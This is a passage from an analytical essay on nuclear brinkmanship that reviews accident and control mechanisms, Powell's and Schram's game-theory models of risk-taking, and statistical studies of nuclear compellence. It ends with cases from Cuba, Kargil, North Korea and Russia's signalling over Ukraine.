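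The first source of risk is accidents. A clear case is the U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace in 1962, when the fighters sent to protect it were carrying nuclear weapons because of the alert. If a pilot had fired one, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have had to decide what to do next. Pauly and McDermott compare this to a climber who slips and lands on a lower ledge, perhaps injured but still able to climb back. Accidents therefore explain only part of the danger. They matter because they force leaders to decide quickly, under strain and with poor information.

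The second mechanism is limited self-control. A leader may have full authority over the weapons and still panic, lose his temper or misread what the other side is doing. According to the psychological research that Pauly and McDermott cite, anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. The desire for revenge can lead people to retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. So the same alert might frighten one leader into a concession and enrage another.

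In 1969 Nixon tried to exploit this mechanism by pretending to be a madman. It failed because the North Vietnamese thought he was calculating and putting on a show. Pauly and McDermott point out that it could also have failed if the North Vietnamese had believed him. A government that gives way to a madman has no reason to expect his threats to stop. A reputation for anger probably helps a leader most when others think he might act rashly if provoked but would keep a bargain afterwards, and that reputation is hard to acquire in a few weeks. Dobrynin's claim in 1973 was simpler. The anger he described had an obvious cause in Egypt, which Washington could address.

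The third mechanism is limited control of others. The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba made a decision Khrushchev would have wanted to make himself. Governments increase this kind of risk when they allow commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking permission. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and at least one captain reportedly ordered his crew to get one ready while American ships were dropping depth charges around him.

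The risk can also come from the enemy, because a state with perfect discipline over its own forces may still take a step that leaves the next decision to its rival. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy wrote to General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, that the Soviets would not believe in the nuclear deterrent unless they saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level and that such fighting could escalate. He accepted that the allies would only partly control when and how nuclear weapons were used. The quarantine of Cuba a year later followed similar reasoning, since it left the next move to Khrushchev.

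I find it hard to read these mechanisms as more than a list of possibilities.

Pauly and McDermott illustrate their theory with examples, some from ancient sieges and colonial wars, but they do not measure how often anger or disobedience has brought nuclear powers closer to war. Their answer to Powell does not depend on such cases being common, because if the disaster is bad enough, even a small chance that a leader will behave irrationally gives a rival something to fear.

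### What the other side has to believe

A harder problem is that the rival may not notice this fear-inducing chance. In the debate led by Hymans and colleagues, the political scientist Marika Landau-Wells points out that coercion depends on what the target believes, and that the threatener's real state of mind matters only if the target can imagine it. A risk of mechanical failure that exists with or without the threat does not add to the pressure on the rival.

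Joshua Rovner, another participant, argues against Pauly and McDermott using a finding they cite themselves. Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to think their adversaries are more united and disciplined than they are. If so, a rival will struggle to believe that a competent government might have an accident with its most important weapons, and will assume that whatever happens is intended. Kennedy's advisers did roughly this on 27 October, when they treated the loss of the U-2 over Cuba as a deliberate Soviet escalation, while Khrushchev knew that his officers had acted on their own. The loss of control seems to have frightened the Soviet government more than the American government it might have intimidated.

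Rovner adds that a government which hints at accidents and unruly officers may seem to lack the resolve to make a plain threat. He thinks such threats may neither coerce anyone nor cause much escalation, because leaders in a crisis are too busy to work out what they mean. Pauly and McDermott agree in principle but reply that the net effect is still unclear. The evidence from 1969 and 1973 favours Rovner's view. Cuba is the exception, but the Americans did not rely on hints there.

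### When a crisis is a contest of risk

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all nuclear crises as alike. In 2019 the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sorted crises by two features. One is whether either side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first, for example because its arsenal might not survive an attack. The other is how well leaders can control escalation. They can control it better when they have firm command of their weapons, know each other's limits, keep nuclear forces away from the fighting and can talk to each other quickly.

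| Type of crisis | Reason to use nuclear weapons first | Control over escalation | What mostly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces as the crisis escalates | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Balance of resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
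| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Nuclear forces | A possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

The Cuban missile crisis fits the brinkmanship type well. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but Kennedy's military chiefs had told him in 1961 that some Soviet weapons would get through even if America struck first. Control was poor in almost every respect. Official messages took about six hours to deliver, and Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took twelve hours to arrive and be decoded.

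The Kargil War shows that the threat of deliberate nuclear use sometimes explains a crisis better than the risk of losing control. Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan signalled that it might use nuclear weapons if India crossed the line in return. India pushed the Pakistanis back with conventional forces but kept its aircraft and soldiers on its own side, even though this increased its casualties. Both governments worried much more about a deliberate Pakistani decision to use nuclear weapons than about an accident, and the risk of accidental escalation had little to do with the result.

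Bell and Macdonald do not classify the other two alerts, but their scheme helps explain why those alerts did so little. In 1969 Washington and Moscow were hardly in a crisis, since nothing had happened between them to make war look likely. In 1973 they had a hotline, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and Kissinger and Dobrynin were in constant touch. Their fleets were close together in the Mediterranean, so the danger was real, but the leaders had much more control over events than Kennedy and Khrushchev had.

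Under this scheme, a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a stronger reason to use them while it still can, which moves a poorly controlled crisis from brinkmanship towards firestorm. In a firestorm crisis, the side with the stronger nuclear force has the advantage, and caring more about the outcome helps less.

### What an alert has to do

An alert gives a government no leverage unless the rival's leaders see it. Soviet leaders clearly saw the alerts of 1962 and 1973. In 1969 Nixon wanted an alert that Soviet intelligence would notice but American newspapers would miss, and he could not know how much of it would reach the Politburo. Hidden danger is useless for coercion, however serious it is. The Americans did not know in 1962 that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so the torpedoes made the crisis more dangerous without putting any pressure on Kennedy.

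The rival also has to understand what the alert is about, as Khrushchev did in 1962. The 1969 bomber flights came with no clear demand. In 1973 the Politburo knew about the alert but could not connect it with Brezhnev's letter, although the officials who ordered the alert thought the connection was obvious.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If the state making the threat can end the danger whenever it likes, its rival can wait for it to do so, as Brezhnev did in 1973. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Paul Bracken warned in his study of nuclear command that even an alert may be difficult or impossible to limit once it has begun. The three American alerts all ended without disaster, which counts against the strongest form of that claim. But the Soviet Union did not answer the alerts of 1969 or 1973 with one of its own, so neither shows what happens when two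 nuclear alerts escalate in response to each other.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the danger reached a point where neither leader could end it by giving orders. Kennedy could cancel an alert, but he could not find a lost pilot over Siberia or give orders to a Soviet battery in Cuba. Ending the danger required settling the dispute that caused it, so he agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey.

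## The mathematics of competing in risk, 1985 to 2025

Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to decide how much danger to accept before settling. Political scientists have since studied that decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose. Robert Powell did much of this work. He objected in 1985 that no rational leader would take the last step to nuclear war, and later built models in which the war can start without anyone taking that step.

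### How much risk a state will accept

Suppose a state values winning a dispute at w, conceding at s and a nuclear disaster at d. It believes that its rival will give way if it holds out, unless disaster comes first, and it puts the probability of disaster at q. Holding out is then worth (1 − q)w + qd on average, while conceding is worth s. The state does at least as well by holding out as long as

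q ≤ (w − s)/(w − d).

The fraction on the right is the state's critical risk. It equals the threshold in Schelling's game, 1/(1 + X), when winning is worth 1, conceding 0 and disaster −X. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls the critical risk "resolve" and writes it as (w + s)/(w + d), because he defines s and d as costs.

If w = 100, s = 40 and d = −1,100, winning is 60 better than conceding, and disaster is 1,200 worse than winning. The critical risk is therefore 60/1,200, or 5 per cent. The units don't matter, because multiplying all three numbers by ten would give the same answer.

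Resolve depends on how a government values conceding and disaster, as well as on how much it wants to win. If conceding were worth −40 instead of 40, the critical risk would rise to nearly 12 per cent, with the prize unchanged. If conceding were still worth 40 but disaster were worth −2,300, the critical risk would fall to 2.5 per cent. A government with little desire to win may therefore still run a high risk because it cannot bear to concede.

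### Risk week by week

The risk of nuclear war in a crisis builds up over time, at a hazard rate. If that rate is 0.5 per cent a week, the chance of getting through 26 weeks without nuclear war is 0.995^26, or about 88 per cent, so the shared risk is about 12 per cent. A state with a critical risk of 5 per cent should concede at once if it expects its rival to hold out that long. If it is sure the rival will give way after ten weeks, it should hold out, because the risk over ten weeks is 4.9 per cent.

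Now suppose the ten weeks pass peacefully and the rival has not given way, but looks certain to do so in another ten. The state has already survived a 4.9 per cent risk, and conceding now would not undo that, so only the further 4.9 per cent it faces should affect its decision. It should therefore carry on. Two sensible decisions in a row can lead a state to run a 9.5 per cent risk over twenty weeks, which it would have refused at the start.

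Usually the state cannot be sure that its rival will give way at all. Suppose it is thinking of holding out for one more week and conceding after that if nothing changes. With a hazard h and a critical risk R, the extra week is worth the danger only if the chance that the rival gives way is at least

[h/(1 − h)] × [(1 − R)/R].

For a hazard of 0.5 per cent and a critical risk of 5 per cent, this comes to about 9.5 per cent. The risk already survived does not appear in the calculation, but the rival's conduct during those weeks still matters, because one that has held out for ten weeks is probably more resolute than it seemed on the first day, and so less likely to give way in the eleventh.

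### Why a crisis needs doubt

If both sides knew each other's critical risk, they would have no reason to compete. Slantchev (2005) explains this in *Lecture 9* of a course on international relations, using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If both knew in advance who would swerve, that driver would do better to stay at home. Powell reaches the same conclusion about states, which need to know only which of them is more resolute, not the exact figures. The less resolute state then has no reason to run any risk, because it would face the danger and lose anyway. A brinkmanship crisis happens only when each side thinks it has a fair chance of outlasting the other.

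The Cuban missile crisis shows how wide this doubt can be. According to *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), the Soviet leadership decided on 22 October, before Kennedy announced the blockade, that it would not let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but it also agreed to look for a better deal. Washington knew none of this. Khrushchev then seems to have raised his demands because the Americans looked less determined than he had feared. Their navy was letting ships through after a brief inspection, and the columnist Walter Lippmann had publicly suggested that the United States trade away its missiles in Turkey. American restraint made an accident less likely, but it may also have prolonged the crisis.

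### Powell's models of 1988 and 1990

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, modelled a crisis as a series of turns. On its turn, a state can back down or escalate, and escalating raises the risk that the crisis gets out of control. Neither state knows how resolute the other is, but each learns something whenever the other escalates. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (Powell 2009), a chapter of a 1990 book that the publisher put online in 2009, describes the same kind of contest, in which one state eventually finds the risk too high and withdraws.

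Powell found in 1988 that the more resolute state may not win, and a simplified example shows why. State A has a critical risk of 10 per cent and State B has 5 per cent. Each escalation carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. If each state looks only one step ahead, the formula for an extra week also applies here. A should escalate only if it sees at least an 18 per cent chance that B will then give way, and B needs at least a 39 per cent chance that A will.

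B moves first and escalates because it thinks there is an even chance that A will give way. A overestimates B's resolve, putting the chance that B will give way at only one in ten. A therefore concedes, although it would have accepted twice as much risk as B for a guaranteed victory.

Powell also found that a state may become *less* likely to win as its resolve increases. This can happen through bluffing. In many games of this kind, a state whose resolve is in doubt escalates only some of the time, and its rival gives way just often enough to make escalating barely worthwhile. For State B, this means that A gives way 39 per cent of the time. If B's critical risk rose to 10 per cent and A knew it, B would find escalation worthwhile even if A gave way only 18 per cent of the time. A could then stand firm more often, and B would win less often.

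Some of Powell's other results from 1988 are equally awkward for crisis management. Reducing misperception can make a crisis more dangerous. Giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make it less likely to issue a challenge. Crises over severe conflicts of interest are less common than crises over milder ones, presumably because a state thinks harder before challenging a rival with a lot to lose.

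### An auction in which both sides pay

In the simplest of his 2003 models, Powell dropped turn-taking. Each state privately decides how much risk it will accept before it quits. The state with the higher limit wins unless war breaks out first, but both states face the risk as it rises to the lower limit. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone, including the losers, pays the second-highest bid.

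States in this auction bid cautiously. Powell looks at a case in which each state thinks the other's critical risk, the most it would accept for certain victory, is as likely to be above 10 per cent as below it. A state whose own critical risk is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because holding out a little longer only slightly raises the chance that the rival will quit. An observer who saw this state withdraw could easily conclude that it had never cared much.

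Powell cites a 1986 result by the economist Barry Nalebuff, who showed that when the danger in this kind of contest grows faster, states make up for it by dropping out sooner. At a hazard of 1 per cent a week, five weeks carry the same 4.9 per cent risk as ten weeks at 0.5 per cent. The crisis ends earlier, but the same side wins. This counts against the idea that a state can gain an advantage simply by making its alerts and patrols more hazardous. To do that, it would have to change what its rival believes about its resolve, or how much the two sides value the outcome.

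The danger is greatest when neither side can tell who is more resolute. Powell used this to examine American missile defences in a confrontation with a small nuclear power. A working defence makes disaster less damaging for the United States and so raises its critical risk. In the earlier example, raising the value of disaster from −1,100 to −500 would double the critical risk to 10 per cent. If the small state had clearly been more resolute before, it would now be less obvious which side would give way, and the United States would press harder. Powell found that the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States could keep rising as the defences improved, until they were almost flawless. The United States would still be better off on average, because it would win more often.

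In this auction, a state does better when its rival believes it is more resolute. This result fits the usual picture of brinkmanship better than the 1988 results do. Both sets of results follow from their assumptions, so the disagreement is about which game a real crisis resembles.

### When military power adds to the risk

Conventional forces play almost no part in these models, although they clearly mattered in the Caribbean in 1962. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added them as a trade-off. A challenger that uses more military power is more likely to get its way, but it also increases the danger that the fighting will get out of control.

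Suppose a challenger with the payoffs used above can send a small force, which has a 40 per cent chance of success, or a large one, which has a 70 per cent chance. An irresolute defender will not let the danger grow, so neither force carries any nuclear risk. If the defender is resolute, the small force brings a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war and the large force a 5 per cent chance. Against an irresolute defender, the large force is worth 82 on average and the small one 64. Against a resolute defender, the large force is worth only about 23 and the small one about 52. The challenger should send the large force if it thinks the chance of facing a resolute defender is below about 38 per cent, and the small force otherwise.

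Powell's main result has the same form. The more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less military power the challenger uses. A determined defender can therefore limit the scale of an attack even if it cannot prevent one.

The model also formalizes an old idea called the stability-instability paradox. When each extra unit of force adds more nuclear risk, large wars become less likely but small ones more likely, because challengers keep their attacks limited. India's restraint in the Kargil War fits this well.

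### Schram's model of short and long wars

Powell (2015) assumed that more force always means more nuclear risk. Schram disagrees in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), because a stronger force may also end the war sooner.

In his model, a defender first chooses how large a conventional force to field. This determines p, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to make a challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight. If they do fight, the war can end in nuclear disaster, with a hazard of n, or in a conventional victory for one side, with a hazard of α/(p(1 − p)). The constant α sets the general speed at which wars finish. The conventional hazard is lowest when p is 0.5, since evenly matched armies trade victories and defeats and neither has a clear reason to stop. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

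n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))).

Here are the results with n = 0.01 and α = 0.1, counting time in weeks.

| Defender's chance of winning (p) | Conventional hazard | Expected length of the war | Chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.4 weeks | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 2.1 weeks | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.9 weeks | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.11 | 0.5 weeks | 0.5% |

The weekly nuclear hazard is the same in every row. The one-sided wars are safer only because they are shorter, which leaves less time for a false warning, a misread map or an attack that happens to damage the enemy's nuclear command system. A war that the defender is almost certain to lose is just as short, so a p of 0.1 also gives 0.9 per cent.

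This holds only if the hazard stays the same when one side attacks with overwhelming force. Schram says researchers should also study cases in which a larger first blow is itself more dangerous. In the example above, the hazard would have to rise from 0.01 to about 0.028 to make the one-sided war at p = 0.9 as risky as the even one. An offensive that threatened the enemy's nuclear weapons might well raise it that much.

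Nuclear danger also has a mixed effect on deterrence, because it frightens the defender as well as the challenger. For deterrence to work, the defender must be willing to fight and the challenger must prefer not to. If v is the value of what they are fighting over, c the loss from each week of fighting and N the loss from a nuclear exchange, the defender is willing to fight only if p is at least 1 − αv/(c + nN). The challenger stays away only if p is at least αv/(c + nN), where v, c and N are now the challenger's own values.

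Suppose v is 60, c is 1 and N is 1,000 for both sides. If the nuclear hazard is 0.007, the defender needs a 75 per cent chance of winning to deter the challenger. At 0.01 it needs only 55 per cent, because the extra danger discourages the challenger. At 0.02 it needs 71 per cent, because the challenger knows that the defender would not fight with a lower chance. So a moderate increase in danger can replace some conventional forces, but if the danger rises further the defender needs more of them again.

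Schram thinks nuclear risk helped protect West Germany, which both superpowers valued highly. He suggests that using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam might have made the United States less willing to keep fighting.

Schram's main historical case is Hungary in 1956, which Schelling had explained by the West's unwillingness to risk war. Schram adds that the danger of war may also have encouraged the Soviet Union to act fast. It sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and crushed the revolution in about a week. When Khrushchev's son later asked him why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that "everything happened so quickly" that they might not have had time. The remark fits the theory, but Schram admits that a government has many reasons to end a revolt quickly. He makes a similar argument about Kashmir in 2019, when India sent at least 40,000 extra soldiers and police as it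 ended the region's autonomy, though he has no record of Indian leaders' private discussions.

Schram and Powell also disagree about how a state can prove its resolve. According to Schram, a state in Powell's 2015 model loses nothing by threatening a higher risk unless war breaks out, so an irresolute state can make the same threat as a resolute one. The resolute state can set itself apart only by sometimes going to war. In Schram's model, it can deter the challenger by building a larger army than an irresolute state would be willing to pay for. If he is right, a state that wants to appear resolute without fighting would do better to buy conventional forces than to manipulate nuclear risk. This is discouraging for a lagging state that hoped to make up for its weakness by raising the risk of nuclear war.

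In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Schram and Kenkel looked for results that hold across a wide variety of bargaining games. When the two sides compete only by raising the background risk of nuclear war, more resolute states broadly take greater risks and do better. But when resolve also makes a state more willing to compete with limited military measures, a more resolute state may choose less risky measures, so a government that avoids nuclear danger is not necessarily the less resolute one.

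### Which numbers to use

The payoffs in these examples are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Analysts can argue that conceding would be worse for one government than for another, but they have no good way to decide whether nuclear war would be 12 times or 1,200 times as bad as losing the dispute. Leaders may never have thought about it in these terms. In the first example, the critical risk would fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent if the payoff for disaster were 12,000 below the payoff for winning instead of 1,200 below.

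Powell says his figures are only meant to be suggestive. To keep the 2003 model solvable, he assumes that payoffs stay the same throughout the crisis and that the states can't change how quickly the risk grows. Each state in these models is a single calculating actor, with no angry ministers or disobedient officers, though such people are part of the reason the risk exists.

The Cuban missile crisis does not fit several of these assumptions. Dixit and colleagues took their title from a remark by Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary, on Saturday 27 October. By then the Americans had planned an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday, so the danger was rising sharply from day to day, and much of it came from a deliberate decision. The crisis also ended in a bargain that gave each side something, rather than a win for one side and a loss for the other.

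Dixit and colleagues tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war by modelling the crisis as a contest in which both sides create risk. They chose figures consistent with participants' estimates, and the resulting risk was, in their words, "frighteningly high". The model converts the participants' fears into a consistent set of odds, but it cannot be used to check whether those fears were accurate.

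Schram's model does not apply to the Cuban missile crisis, because the nuclear risk there arose without a conventional war. It also leaves out disputes in which a state's survival is at stake, and some governments may come to see a rival's AI as a threat to their own survival.

The historical record cannot supply the missing hazard rates either. Suppose historians agreed on twenty comparable crises between nuclear powers, none of which ended in nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war in all twenty would have been 12 per cent if each crisis carried a 10 per cent risk, 82 per cent if each carried a 1 per cent risk, and 98 per cent if each carried a 0.1 per cent risk. The record would therefore be evidence against a 10 per cent risk, but it would barely help to distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. That difference matters because a rival with a critical risk of 0.5 per cent would give way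 at 1 per cent and hold out at 0.1 per cent.

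## Whether nuclear threats have worked, and for weaker states in particular

It is easier to find out who got what they wanted in past crises than how close those crises came to nuclear war, which nobody can measure. The January 2013 issue of *International Organization* included two statistical studies of crisis outcomes that seemed to contradict each other. One found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis, while the other found that nuclear weapons do not help a state to compel anyone.

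### The two studies of 2013

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used brinkmanship theory to argue that a state with the larger arsenal can run a higher risk of nuclear war because it can expect to suffer less in one. In Powell's models, that state has a higher critical risk. The argument could hold even if both sides had a secure second strike, since losing thirty cities is worse than losing ten.

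To test the idea, Kroenig took 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the International Crisis Behavior data set. Some crises involved more than two such states, so Kroenig split them into pairs of states and entered each pair twice, once from each side. This gave 52 observations. The side with more warheads was more likely to win, both in a simple comparison and after adjustment for other factors.

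In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) asked whether states with nuclear weapons are better at compellence than states without them. They used Sechser's list of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state made a demand and threatened force. States sometimes made threats jointly, so the list contains 242 challenger-target pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Sechser and Fuhrmann set out their results at length in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

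| Measure | Challenger with nuclear weapons | Challenger without them |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors being equal | 29% | 41% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

Threats by nuclear-armed challengers against targets without nuclear weapons were no more successful than other threats. They succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for all the others.

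The gap between 29 and 41 per cent could easily be due to chance, so Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons make little difference, not that they are a handicap. Nuclear states also don't mobilise and parade their forces noticeably more often than other states, as we would expect if nuclear weapons made leaders bolder in a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann think this is because leaders prefer to stay in control and so rarely create the danger that Schelling's theory of brinkmanship requires.

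Most of the targets in this study had no nuclear weapons, so it provides limited evidence about contests between nuclear powers. Sechser and Fuhrmann list only four failed threats by one nuclear state against another: three Soviet threats to China and one Indian threat to Pakistan. Many of the other failed threats by nuclear states had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. For example, when South Africa told Botswana in 1985 to stop helping anti-apartheid rebels, its small nuclear arsenal was still a secret.

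### Why the results differ

Both results could be true, because nuclear weapons might do little for compellence in general while the size of the arsenals still mattered when two nuclear states confronted each other. But in March 2013 the three scholars argued on the blog Duck of Minerva about whether the other side's evidence was sound.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, objected that entering each crisis twice adds no information. For example, if the stronger side won 14 of 20 crises, a result at least that good would occur by luck about 6 per cent of the time. Entering every crisis twice changes the record to 28 out of 40, and the probability falls below 1 per cent. Kroenig had used a standard correction for observations linked in this way, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found errors in the variable it relied on. When they fixed them, Kroenig's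 main result held but was weaker. They also pointed out that if each crisis is counted once, the stronger and weaker sides won at similar rates.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 shows how much findings about nuclear superiority depend on how cases are coded. Kroenig codes it as a Soviet victory, and since the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, the case ought to count against the claim that superiority helps. But his data also include Soviet victories over Britain and France, which had fewer warheads, and these support the claim. Britain and France were relying on American protection, and when Sechser and Fuhrmann took alliances into account, the effect of superiority disappeared. In *Threading the Needle*, a study of conventional military threats in nuclear crises, Bowen (2026) treats the same crisis as a Soviet failure. Khrushchev had demanded that Western troops leave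 West Berlin, and they stayed.

The choice of cases also matters. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything of the other. Sechser's list leaves out such cases, but its strict definition of success also produces odd results. In 1969 the Soviet Union pressed China to negotiate over their border, partly by hinting that it might attack Chinese nuclear sites. China did negotiate, but the threat counts as a failure because some fighting came first. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried looser definitions that allowed fewer than 100 deaths and partial compliance, and still found no advantage for nuclear states.

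Kroenig (2013) thought Sechser's list must be faulty, because almost nothing in it predicted success. Conventional strength did not seem to help, and in some versions of the analysis weaker states did better. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that conventional strength and the stakes did not predict the winner in Kroenig's study either. They added that weak states often have good reasons to resist powerful ones, such as protecting their reputation.

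A harder problem for both studies is that governments choose which crises to enter. If a state is sure to get its way, its rival may give in before anyone makes a threat, and the success never appears in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for signs of this and found that only 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states, so nuclear states do not seem to have made unusually difficult demands. A statistical model that estimated both the chance of a threat and its chance of success gave much the same result. These checks help, but nobody can count the concessions governments made quietly.

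### Later tests

Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win when the two arsenals are of similar size, but has no advantage when its arsenal is vastly larger. They attribute this to the same selection problem. They argue that a state with a tiny arsenal will usually give way before a crisis begins, unless giving way would also threaten its existence, so the weak states that do enter such crises are unusually determined. A lagging state that cares only moderately about a dispute would not acquire that determination by starting a crisis.

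Other researchers have also found that the number of warheads matters less than Kroenig thought. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result depended on coding choices, and that a second-strike capability predicted success more reliably than a larger arsenal. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested deterrence instead and found that a larger arsenal does not make nuclear rivals less likely to start a crisis.

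In a study of conventional forces in the *Texas National Security Review*, Bowen identified 13 demands that one nuclear power had made of another while threatening, at least in part, to win a limited conventional victory. Only five worked, although two of the 13 came from the war in Ukraine, which was still going on when he wrote.

Bowen argues that such a demand succeeds under two conditions. The challenger must be able to win a limited battle without crossing lines that would set off a much bigger war. It must also have nuclear forces strong enough that the loser would not dare to escalate. The loser then has to choose between conceding and doing something far more dangerous. All five successes met both conditions. But Bowen already knew how each case had ended when he judged whether it met them, and some of the judgements were close. For example, he calls the American plan to bomb and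 invade Cuba only "somewhat limited".

His account of Cuba gives reason to doubt that the nuclear alert moved Khrushchev much. Khrushchev probably heard about the move to DEFCON 2 on 25 October 1962, but his terms then changed with his fear of an invasion. He made his first offer on 26 October, when Soviet intelligence reported that an invasion was imminent. When no attack came the next day, he decided that the Americans probably would not dare, and added the demand about Turkey. He then heard that Robert Kennedy had warned the Soviet ambassador about preparations for an attack, and he hurried to settle.

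So a deliberate conventional attack seems to have worried him more than the alert. But the two dangers are hard to separate, because the Soviet forces in Cuba were outnumbered ten to one, and one of their commanders later said they could have stopped a full invasion only with tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield.

### Pakistan in 1999 and 2025

In the Kargil War of 1999, Pakistani troops advanced 8 to 12 kilometres beyond the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts overlooking a highway that supplied Indian forces. Pakistan wanted India to accept these gains. It seems to have expected that India could not retake the posts and would be reluctant to widen the war because both countries now had nuclear weapons.

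India's foreign minister at first opposed using aircraft at all. On 25 May the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, allowed air strikes but forbade the pilots to cross the Line of Control. In Bowen's view, Pakistan's nuclear posture made India more cautious, so Pakistan probably deterred a wider attack.

Pakistan failed to make India accept its gains, and India compelled it to give them up by winning on the ground while keeping the war small. Indian soldiers recaptured the most important heights in June and early July without crossing the Line of Control. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask for help in ending the war, and on 4 July Pakistan announced that it would withdraw.

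India tried compellence again after militants attacked its parliament in December 2001. It mobilised more than 500,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan stop supporting militants and hand over 20 suspects. Pakistan tested nuclear-capable missiles during the crisis, and India's foreign ministry dismissed the tests as "missile antics". Pakistan promised to curb the militants but did not hand over the suspects. Bowen thinks India failed mainly because it had no quick, limited way to win. It lacked suitable helicopters for raids across the line, and Pakistani troops had already reinforced the border. Pakistan's nuclear weapons probably helped deter an invasion, but its conventional defences were important too.

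In May 2025 India went much further than it had in 1999. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India attacked targets inside Pakistan, and over four days the fighting spread to air bases far from the disputed line. President Trump said afterwards that American diplomacy had stopped a nuclear conflict. But Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts found that neither government had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had.

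The crisis therefore provides no evidence about whether a nuclear threat can compel India, but it does suggest that Pakistan's arsenal now deters less. India may still have ruled out a full invasion for fear of nuclear war, but it no longer treated the Line of Control as a limit for its attacks. Both governments claimed victory, so the outcome would be hard to code in a data set that has to record one winner.

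### North Korea in 2017

North Korea is far weaker than the United States in both conventional and nuclear forces. In July 2017 it tested its first intercontinental missiles. Trump, then in his first term, threatened "fire and fury", and North Korea replied with a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, then said he would watch the Americans a little longer. North Korea never fired the missiles towards Guam, but it fired two others over Japan and, in September, tested its most powerful nuclear bomb.

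American officials considered a limited strike on North Korea but did not carry one out. North Korea's new nuclear weapons may have deterred them, but the conventional artillery within range of Seoul may have too, since it had protected North Korea for decades before the country had any nuclear weapons. Trump may also never have meant to attack. The United States failed to compel Kim to give up his nuclear weapons.

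North Korea had long demanded an end to joint American and South Korean military exercises. When Trump met Kim in Singapore in June 2018, he suspended the largest exercises, calling them provocative and expensive. Kim had already stopped testing missiles and bombs, so the danger was falling before Trump made the concession. The fear of war in 2017 may have made both leaders keener to talk, but the result looks more like a trade than successful compellence. Trump refused when Kim asked for relief from the most important sanctions at a second summit in Hanoi in February 2019.

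The crisis also led to a false alarm in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, when an emergency worker sent out a warning of an incoming missile. Officials took 38 minutes to correct it on people's phones, and many people there believed they were about to die. There is little evidence that the alarm led to any American concession.

### Russia and the first weapons for Ukraine

Russia has made the longest recent attempt to use nuclear fear against other nuclear powers. Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, it has used that fear to try to stop Western governments from arming Ukraine. Its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's, but its nuclear arsenal is about as large as the United States'.

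Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich considers this count badly inflated, because most of the 135 were allusions to nuclear war rather than explicit threats, or symbolic gestures rather than real preparations to use nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), which coded the exchanges between the two sides, reached a similar conclusion, finding that most Russian signals focused on the danger that escalation could get out of control.

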